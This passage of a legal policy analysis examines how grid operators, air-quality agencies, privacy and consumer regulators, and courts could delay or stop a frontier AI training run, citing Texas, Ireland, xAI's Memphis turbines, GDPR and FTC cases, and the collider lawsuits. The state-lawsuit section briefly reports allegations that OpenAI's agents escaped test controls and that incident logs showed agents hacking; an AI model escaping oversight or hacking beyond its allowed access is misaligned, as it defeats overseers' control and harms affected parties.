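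More than 1,800 projects were asking for over 474 gigawatts, and data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of that. The grid's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Much of the queue was speculative. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it excluded 373, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from Batch Zero and conditionally placed 204, with 66 gigawatts, in the top tier. The audit may therefore help developers with real projects by removing competitors for the same power lines.

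Developers have to disclose their tax breaks, water use, cooling technology, power sources, owners and plans for limiting noise. The audit applies equally to sites for training AI, mining cryptocurrency and storing files. It probably doesn't cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso, or sites that generate all their own power without a grid connection, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting up without ERCOT.

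On 21 September, Abbott directed the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until ERCOT had finished, so a developer that had planned to avoid the grid with its own gas plant now had to wait for an air permit. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but ERCOT's pause had no announced end as of 28 November. ERCOT was due to give the commission two reports by 10 December, which the commissioners planned to discuss on 17 December.

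### The governor's authority

Abbott gave his August direction in a public letter, which by itself probably bound nobody. In *In re Abbott* (2022), the Texas Supreme Court considered an earlier letter telling the state's child-welfare agency to investigate certain families. The court said he was free to express his views but the law did not compel the agency to follow them. Abbott appoints the utility commissioners, who have their own statutory power over ERCOT, so he could expect cooperation. A court would still have to find the authority for the pause in the powers of the commission and ERCOT.

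ERCOT's rules required it to tell utilities by 7 August how it had classified each project. It missed that deadline and three days later asked the commission for a "good cause exception" under a general provision that lets the commission excuse compliance with its rules. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that ERCOT already had the power to demand documents and check whether sites were ready. It had planned to make those checks during the study, but the governor's letter made them a condition of entry. The commission did not rule on the request at its meeting on 14 August, so the pause ran for at least 11 days without the exception ERCOT thought it needed.

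A developer might have had a decent argument about those 11 days, but National Law Review's account mentions no lawsuit. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2023 that ERCOT, although formally a private non-profit, shares the state's immunity from suit, and that the commission has exclusive jurisdiction over many complaints against it. A developer would have to complain first to the commission, which was overseeing the audit. It would also be challenging ERCOT, which decides its place in the queue.

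If the company in the standard example had finished its Texas site on 3 August, by 28 November it would have waited 117 days to switch on, longer than the whole training run. Idle equipment would have cost it about $3 billion. A company that had only a plan would have lost much less. It would have posted $50 million in security to enter Batch Zero, at $50,000 per megawatt, and could look for power in another state. But under draft rules, if it withdrew, it would get back only 20 per cent of the security left after paying the utility's costs.

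### Ireland's restriction of new connections

Ireland had already used a connection policy to restrict data centres around Dublin for about four years. Its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, consulted in June 2021 on whether to impose a moratorium. Data centres used 14 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity that year, and the grid operator, EirGrid, feared winter power shortages.

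In November 2021 the regulator used the Electricity Regulation Act 1999, a general law on electricity, to direct the network companies to assess each application against set criteria. These were whether the site was in a part of the grid with little spare capacity, whether it would bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could reduce its demand on request. Dublin had very little spare capacity, and EirGrid then indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres there until 2028, which was in practice a moratorium, although the regulator had decided against a formal one.

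Data centres with existing contracts could still connect and expand, so the restriction did not prevent rapid growth. By 2024, data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity. Some developers tried to avoid the grid by generating power from gas on site, as developers in Texas would later do. The government said in 2022 that these "islanded" data centres went against national policy, mainly because of their emissions.

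In December 2025 the regulator replaced the restriction with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the demand it requests. It must also meet 80 per cent of its annual demand from new renewable sources in Ireland, but has several years to reach that level. These conditions are expensive for a gigawatt site, but a wealthy developer can meet them, and they do not restrict what it trains there.

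The regulator had stronger formal authority than Abbott because a statute allowed it to set the terms of access to the network. Its consultation before acting took about five months, which is longer than the standard training run.

### Cutting off an existing customer

The Texas and Irish measures concerned customers still waiting for power. A utility with a monopoly over an area must normally serve anyone there who meets its terms, and it may not treat similar customers differently without a good reason. A shortage of capacity is a good reason to make a new customer wait, but a much weaker reason to cut off one existing customer for months, because the utility has already planned for that customer's demand and signed a contract.

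Utilities can disconnect customers for reasons listed in their rules, such as unpaid bills, dangerous equipment or meter tampering. The Constitution may also require publicly owned utilities to follow a fair procedure. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a city-owned utility had repeatedly cut off a family's service during a billing dispute. The Supreme Court held that before disconnecting customers, the utility had to tell them how to contest a bill, because state law entitled them to service unless there was cause to end it.

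Officials have sometimes tried to cut off a service because of what the customer was doing with it. In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), California's highest court considered a rule that made telephone companies disconnect a customer when police said he was using his line illegally. The court held that police first had to show a magistrate probable cause. Training a frontier model is legal, so a utility would have a weaker case than the California police did if it disconnected the company on day 30 because officials feared the model.

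The clearest power over a connected customer is emergency curtailment. When supply falls so low that the whole grid might fail, the grid operator orders utilities to cut demand, and they can disconnect customers immediately without a hearing. During the winter storm of February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to more than four million homes and businesses. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which news reports described as creating a kill switch. It requires large customers that connect after that year to have equipment that lets them be shut off in such an emergency. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can also tell many of them to reduce demand or switch to backup generators.

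An emergency order under the statute could interrupt the standard run. But grid emergencies usually last hours or days, and the company would restart from its checkpoint when the power returned. An official who kept the site off for 70 days while the grid had spare power would be using the statute outside its purpose, and the company could probably get a court to intervene. The grid is also unlikely to need the whole gigawatt for that long. An operator could ask the company to stop for a few hours each evening, which would delay the model by some weeks.

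Sudden swings in electricity demand are one grid problem that does concern training in particular, because thousands of chips in a training cluster start and pause together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3.1, and a gigawatt cluster could produce much larger ones. A grid operator could reasonably require the company to keep those swings within a limit, and could enforce the limit on day 30 even if the site had a connection agreement. The company could then smooth its demand with batteries or by running dummy calculations on idle chips, and continue training.

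### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, avoided the wait for grid power by installing gas turbines, first for its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. County officials accepted for months that portable turbines did not need an air permit, then issued one for 15 turbines in July 2025. For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, the company put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. A Mississippi agency therefore became responsible for air permits for the turbines powering a data centre in Tennessee.

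The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major new source of pollution. In an area that meets federal air standards, such as the county around Southaven, a source is generally major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The owner must show that the plant will not push air pollution over the federal limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. States issue the permits under plans that the federal EPA approves and can also enforce.

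xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organisation filed in federal court on 14 April. The turbines could produce about 495 megawatts and emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. At that rate a one-gigawatt plant could emit about 3,400 tons, so the standard example would almost certainly need a permit unless the company accepted strict limits on its emissions. By October xAI had 69 turbines at Southaven.

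Mississippi's environmental agency had told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permit for its turbines because they were "temporary" and "mobile". Each stood on a trailer and could run for up to 12 months. Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI is likely to prevail in NAACP data center lawsuit* (2026) defended this position, describing the turbines as a temporary power source until a grid connection was available and arguing that emission sources running for less than a year often fall outside the rules on preconstruction permits.

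A federal standard for gas turbines counts a turbine as stationary if it does not move while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. The EPA also confirmed, in a revised rule quoted by the NAACP, that it had historically treated portable turbines as stationary sources. If that argument were right despite these rules, the air-permit system would hardly affect the standard example, because a company could bring in turbines on trailers, train its model for 100 days and remove them with eight months to spare. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the state let some of xAI's turbines run for another five months because the company's permanent plant was late, which further weakened the claim that they were temporary.

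### The Justice Department's intervention

The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets private parties enforce the Act when officials do not. It asked the court to order the turbines shut off until xAI had the required permits, and to impose a penalty of $124,426 per day of violation. To show standing, it described members who live nearby, including a nurse less than a mile away who wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A group worried only about what xAI's model, Grok, might do would have had no comparable injury.

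On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the Act lets the government intervene in any citizen suit and that this must include a right to have the suit dismissed. Otherwise, the department said, private groups would exercise the President's constitutional power to enforce federal law. A Pentagon official added that Grok had helped American forces direct 2,000 munitions at targets in Iran within 96 hours, and that a loss of electrical power would damage military work. The department claimed that courts could not review these reasons.

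The statute fit this theory poorly. It blocks a citizen suit over emission limits when the government is already "diligently prosecuting" its own case, and here the government did not want to prosecute anyone. *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, noted that the department had hardly explained how that provision supported a general veto.

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that gave the government the right to end the suit, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. Within days, the government filed a formal claim asking her to declare that it did have that right, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill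 pollution case against xAI* (2026).

On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan and that citizen suits do not violate the Constitution. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) quoted her reasoning that the plaintiffs are not using the government's executive power, because they sue in their own name and seek penalties to redress their own harm. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reported that the government was still seeking permission to appeal her first ruling on 30 November.

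These rulings are good precedents for neighbours of other data centres, although a higher court may reverse them. They did not stop xAI, and when Judge Brown issued her October rulings, she had not decided the NAACP's May request for a preliminary injunction to turn off the turbines. By the end of November the case had lasted 230 days, long enough for two 100-day training runs.

The daily penalty would not stop a determined company either. It would total about $8.7 million over the remaining 70 days of the standard run, while leaving the site idle would cost $1.9 billion, so a company that expected to lose in court might still finish the model and pay. Only an injunction would affect the run directly, and a judge would have to weigh the harm from the exhaust against the cost of a shutdown and the claims about national security.

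Federal officials who wanted to stop a site would have quicker options. According to the department's brief, the EPA can issue orders, seek injunctions and block construction of a plant that lacks a permit. The Act also has an emergency provision for pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". In May 2021 the EPA used it to order the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands to stop operating for 60 days, after it sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. A 60-day order issued on day 30 would cover most of the remaining run, but the turbine exhaust would have to present a comparably urgent danger.

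Because the government has wide discretion over enforcement, it could use this power to favour some developers over others. If two developers ran turbines without permits, officials could act against only one. That company could claim selective enforcement, but courts usually require evidence that officials had an improper motive and treated similar companies better. The department's defence of xAI would be useful evidence for a rival in that position.

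### Curing the violation

An air-quality order lasts only as long as the violation. Once the company obtains a permit, installs pollution controls or buys grid power, the agency has no lawful reason to keep the site closed. Mississippi had already approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines for xAI, according to the NAACP, which opposed it. In August xAI said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, though this could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

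A company that passes the Texas audit, or brings enough generation to satisfy the Irish regulator, likewise removes the grounds for refusing it a grid connection. If officials kept refusing because they feared the model, the company could challenge them under their own rules. Officials could in theory make a promise about training a condition of the connection, but they would need to explain how it related to a reliable electricity supply.

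Even so, a cure can take far longer than a training run. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge, a federal laboratory, that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. A developer at stage A that cannot get a grid connection may therefore lack turbines for its own plant, even if it has a clear legal right to build one.

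## Data-protection and consumer-protection orders against AI training

Privacy and consumer-protection regulators enforce rules about how a company obtained its data and what it told the public. They therefore need to know what a data centre's chips are computing, whereas a utility or an air-quality agency can delay the data centre without knowing. In Europe they have persuaded X and Meta to stop training on particular data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made several smaller companies delete finished models.

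### European posts and Grok

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis for anything it does with personal data, including training a model on it. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with a "lead" regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for X, Meta and, since 2024, OpenAI.

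On 7 May 2024, X began using the public posts of its European users to train xAI's model Grok. X included everyone by default, so users who objected had to change a setting. It later added some safeguards, but the Irish regulator argued that these were inadequate and too late, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In early August, the regulator applied to the High Court in Dublin under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, the first such action by a lead regulator in Europe. Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024) explains that the regulator can use this section when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It can ask for an order to "suspend, restrict or prohibit" the use of personal data, according to Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024).

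X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). Syrenis, a privacy-software company, cites a TechCrunch report that X had also promised to delete the data.

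A company that breaks an undertaking to a court can be held in contempt, so X's promise bound it about as firmly as an injunction would have. But the judge never decided whether the training was unlawful. The undertaking also did not stop Grok, and xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after X agreed to the suspension. The regulator opened a fuller inquiry into the training in April 2025.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

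On 30 March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding an age check, a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The order did not interrupt a training run, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4 and continued its work in the United States.

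The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found, among other violations, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", and it ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). Neither measure required OpenAI to delete a model. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

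The court ruled only on jurisdiction. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even though the alleged violations were older. The Irish regulator will presumably have to settle the open question of whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training.

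The Garante can still take urgent measures without waiting for the Irish regulator. Under the GDPR, these last at most three months and apply only in Italy. Three months would cover most of a 100-day training run, but the Garante could hardly use such a measure against a run in Texas.

### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

Meta planned to begin training its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults on 26 June 2024. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. Meta agreed on 14 June without a court order. The pause lasted more than 11 months, but it covered only training on the European posts. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, whose training run lasted 78 days, in July 2024, during the pause.

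In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI models on users' public posts on 27 May. It notified users and gave them a form to object. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. After a preliminary examination, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and could not reasonably achieve the same result by milder means. They also noted that users could object or make their posts private. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, who had been considering urgent measures of his own, dropped the idea after the ruling.

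Meta gave people notice and a way to refuse before it began training, while X began training before it had done so. If that difference decided the outcomes, a developer can avoid most European orders by planning a few months ahead.

### What the Federal Trade Commission must prove

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies instead on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

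According to the Institute for Law & AI, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

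Section 5 of the FTC Act covers practices that are "likely" to cause harm, so the FTC can act before anyone has been hurt. The Institute suggests that releasing a model without proper safety practices could be unfair, and that the FTC could impose better practices through settlements, as it has done for data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), an appeals court upheld the FTC's authority to bring data-security cases after hackers stole the card details of more than 600,000 hotel guests. A hotel chain could therefore be liable for what criminals did to its customers. However, a model still in training has no customers, and the Institute cites commentators who call section 5 an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

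The FTC has also retreated from one of the theories the Institute relied on, that a company can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive. In 2024 it used that theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman.

Under section 13(b) of the Act, the FTC can ask a federal court to stop a practice quickly if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge weighs the FTC's chances of winning against the harm an injunction would do. The FTC has traditionally not had to prove irreparable harm, as a private plaintiff must. Once the injunction is granted, the FTC has 20 days to begin its own administrative case, or the injunction lapses. Such a case often takes more than a year, so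 a preliminary injunction on day 30 would determine what happened to the standard run.

The wording of section 13(b) excludes violations that have ended. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), an appeals court dismissed a case because the company had stopped the disputed conduct five years earlier. A past incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, would not be enough unless the FTC could show similar conduct was continuing or about to happen.

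### Orders to delete a model

Several FTC settlements have required companies to destroy models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, kept the photos of users who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It also used customers' photos to develop face-recognition software. In 2021 it agreed to delete the photos it had wrongly kept and any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' photos.

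WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children through a diet app without their parents' consent. In 2022 it paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the algorithms it had built from the data. The FTC went further in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete its models and stop using such systems for five years. This was a substantial ban on operating an AI system under a general law, although it applied to surveillance in shops.

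Because these companies settled, no judge decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete a model. Their models were also worth far less than a frontier model, whose owner would have strong reason to fight a deletion order. The owner would cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) allows injunctions against future conduct but not refunds of past gains. The FTC could reply that the company continues the violation each time it uses the model.

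### Removing the data on day 30

Suppose the company in the standard example has trained on a social network's posts without a legal right to use them, and a regulator finds out on day 30. An order like X's undertaking would require the company to filter the posts out of its remaining data. The company could probably resume training within days, since one network's posts are usually a small part of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data.

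The partly trained model is a bigger problem. Developers normally shuffle their data, so by day 30 the weights reflect some data from every source, and nobody can reliably remove the influence of particular posts. An order like the one against Everalbum would make the company delete its checkpoints and start again, at a cost of about $810 million in equipment time. Moving to another site would not help, because the order would apply to every copy the company held. But the company could start the new run the same day with cleaned data.

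European regulators can also, in principle, order a company to erase a model it trained on unlawfully processed data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, accepted this in December 2024, provided the order is proportionate. A developer would argue that erasing a whole model over a small fraction of its data is disproportionate, and would have a good chance of winning unless it had ignored earlier warnings.

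A regulator could disrupt training far more by objecting to data that the company cannot replace. Frontier models are trained on copies of much of the public web, which has personal details scattered throughout. No filter could satisfy a law that required each person's consent, but the Board accepted that a developer may instead rely on a legitimate interest if people's rights do not outweigh it. The Cologne judges reasoned the same way about Meta. The GDPR doesn't cover an American developer that has no European establishment, offers nothing to people in Europe and does not monitor them, but few frontier companies fit that description.

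### The 2026 inquiry and the state lawsuits

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents.

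By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Ferguson had said in September that the incident logs showed systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. That view makes a case easier to bring, because the FTC could treat an agent's hacking as the company's own conduct.

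In a proposed policy on personalised pricing, Ferguson's FTC accepted that Congress had not authorised it to ban the practice entirely and said it would pursue deceptive or unfair instances, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026). By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against a particular developer for deceptive or unfair conduct but could not ban frontier training.

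State officials have asked for much more, under state consumer laws that resemble section 5. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. In his motion, Uthmeier relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. He quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could control them.

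OpenAI had already paused its most capable training when Uthmeier filed, and it resumed three days later. Florida's statute also provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", so it is doubtful that an order could reach work outside Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. This limit would not matter if the training took place in the state that sued.

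Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Most of their claims concern children and ChatGPT's advice, but Arkansas also wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. It also seeks a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions no ruling in the earlier state cases by mid-November.

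### Breaking a published safety policy

California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is the clearest attempt to treat a safety claim as deception. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. If Bonta can prove the facts, this is a fairly ordinary deception claim, because the alleged assurances described the company's conduct at the time.

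A published safety policy consists mostly of promises about future conduct, such as pausing if a model becomes able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Such a promise can be deceptive if the developer never meant to keep it or falsely tells customers that it is keeping it. On day 30, the FTC would need evidence that the model had passed the stated limit and that the developer was continuing anyway.

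The company would argue that hardly any customers read such policies, so the promise was not material. The FTC usually presumes that an express claim is material, and a developer that advertises its caution to hospitals and banks would struggle to rebut that presumption. The company would be safer if it changed the policy openly before the model reached the limit. Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause, which shows how easily a company can do this. Existing customers might have grounds to complain about the change, but they would more naturally ask for refunds than for a halt to training.

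Even if the FTC proved deception, the obvious remedy would be to correct the statement, so the company could remove the promise from its website and continue the training run. Courts let the FTC restrict more than the misconduct it has proved, but the order must be clear enough to obey. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. Arkansas has requested a halt "until adequate safeguards are implemented", as quoted in Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. That request would face a similar objection unless the court named the safeguards or the monitor who would approve them.

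Unfairness is a better ground than deception for stopping the training run, because the company cannot fix an unfair practice by editing a policy. But the FTC would have to persuade a judge, before anyone outside the company had used the model, that the training was likely to cause consumers substantial injury.

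## The Large Hadron Collider suits and injunctions against feared harm

In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. They lost, and the court did not rule on the physics. A citizen who asked a judge to stop a training run because of what the model might do would face some of the same obstacles.

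### The suit in Hawaii

The collider is a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets that steer beams of particles into each other. CERN, the European nuclear research organisation, built it under the French-Swiss border. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner described three ways it might end the world. A collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. It might start a reaction that turned the Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of strange matter. Or it might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and set off another runaway reaction.

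CERN's safety group had found "no basis for any concerns". Its main argument was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, joined a brief against the suit.

Judge Helen Gillmor did not decide who was right. Federal courts have only the jurisdiction that Congress gives them, although the legal blog Conflict of Laws remarked in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* that one would expect any court to have jurisdiction over such a case, since the consequences would reach everywhere. The complaint did not identify a basis for jurisdiction, so Gillmor looked for one in NEPA, the environmental-review law that had delayed the Berkeley bacteria test. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii,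 2008), she explained that NEPA applies only to a "major Federal action", which depends on how much federal money and control a project involves.

The United States had paid $531 million, about 9 per cent of the construction cost, and earlier courts had found 10 per cent too little to bring a project under NEPA. It also had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, adding that Congress did not pass NEPA to let such a scientific debate "proceed in federal court". She had already rejected the plaintiffs' appeal to Europe's precautionary principle, because no treaty or statute had made it part of American law.

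### Why fear did not give standing

Wagner appealed. When three appeals judges heard his case in June 2010, the collider had been running at record energies for more than two months. The judges ruled against him in August in a short decision, which Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduced in full.

To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury, a causal link between it and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a favourable ruling would remedy it. Wagner failed on all three. He alleged only "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that a speculative fear is not an injury. The US government had not caused the danger, because CERN controlled the collider. The court also could not help him, because he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit and CERN was not a party.

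The decision is not binding precedent, but other judges would probably follow its reasoning. The Supreme Court has since required plaintiffs to show that a future injury is "certainly impending", or at least that there is a "substantial risk" of it. Causation and remedy would be much easier to show against the company in the standard example, because it runs its own machines in the United States and has to obey an American court. The plaintiff would still have to show a credible threat of injury.

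European opponents also failed. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the start-up in 2008, although Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that it had yet to decide a complaint about the right to life. In Germany, a woman argued that her government, as a member of CERN, had to make CERN limit the collider's energy to a "harmless amount", according to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) ruled her complaint inadmissible as unsubstantiated because she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quoted the court. A court in Münster later rejected a similar appeal based on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black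 Hole, Court Says*. Unlike the American judges, the German judges considered the science, and it counted against the applicants.

### What public funding changes

The collider's opponents could sue governments because the project was publicly funded. The Americans relied on the federal contribution, and the German applicant relied on her country's membership in CERN. Neither argument works against a privately funded training run. A citizen also could not easily force officials to intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution does not generally oblige the government to protect people from private harm.

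The plaintiff would have to sue the company itself, under a law that the company was breaking or about to break. Private ownership helps the plaintiff, because an AI company cannot claim the immunity from many lawsuits that CERN can claim as an international organisation, and a judge can fine or jail executives who defy an order.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

A full trial would take far longer than the 70 days left in the standard run, so the plaintiff would need an early order. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension. Fourteen idle days would cost the company about $380 million. To stop the run for longer, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must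 show four things:

- the plaintiff is likely to win at trial;
- the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm before then without the order;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order;
- the order is in the public interest.

Environmental groups had brought the case to protect whales from the Navy's sonar training off California. The justices found that a lower court had been too lenient in accepting a "possibility" of irreparable harm. They also thought the Navy's need to train outweighed even a likely injury to the whales.

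The requirement that harm be likely is a serious problem for anyone who fears a rare catastrophe. A one per cent chance of disaster is not a likelihood, however many people the disaster would kill. Judge Richard Posner had proposed a different approach in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), which compares the costs of two possible mistakes. The judge should grant the injunction if

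P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H<sub>d</sub> is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly agrees. Suppose the company would lose $1.9 billion and the plaintiff has a 10 per cent chance of winning. The harm to the plaintiff would then have to exceed about $17 billion, which a very large cyberattack might do.

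If the feared harm is the end of the world, almost any chance of winning the case is enough to justify an injunction. By that reasoning, a judge should have stopped the collider. This is a good argument for requiring the plaintiff to show a credible threat before the court weighs anything, and in any case a federal judge today has to apply *Winter*.

Federal rules also require private plaintiffs to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves wrong. A judge can set a low figure, but the company would ask for the full $1.9 billion. Many states exempt themselves from this requirement in their own courts, and some state courts also make the test for an injunction easier for officials to meet. In California, if a public body will probably prove a violation of certain laws, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A state attorney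 general is therefore a more realistic plaintiff than a private citizen.

### Nuisance and the Arizona feedlot

Florida and Arkansas asked courts to restrict OpenAI's work under consumer law. Nuisance law may suit a feared physical harm better, because it doesn't require anyone to have bought something or believed a false statement. A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a person's use of land. A public nuisance interferes with a right the community shares. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, different from everyone else's, but an attorney general does not need one. Neighbours could already sue over a data centre's noise or fumes, but the company could fix those problems.

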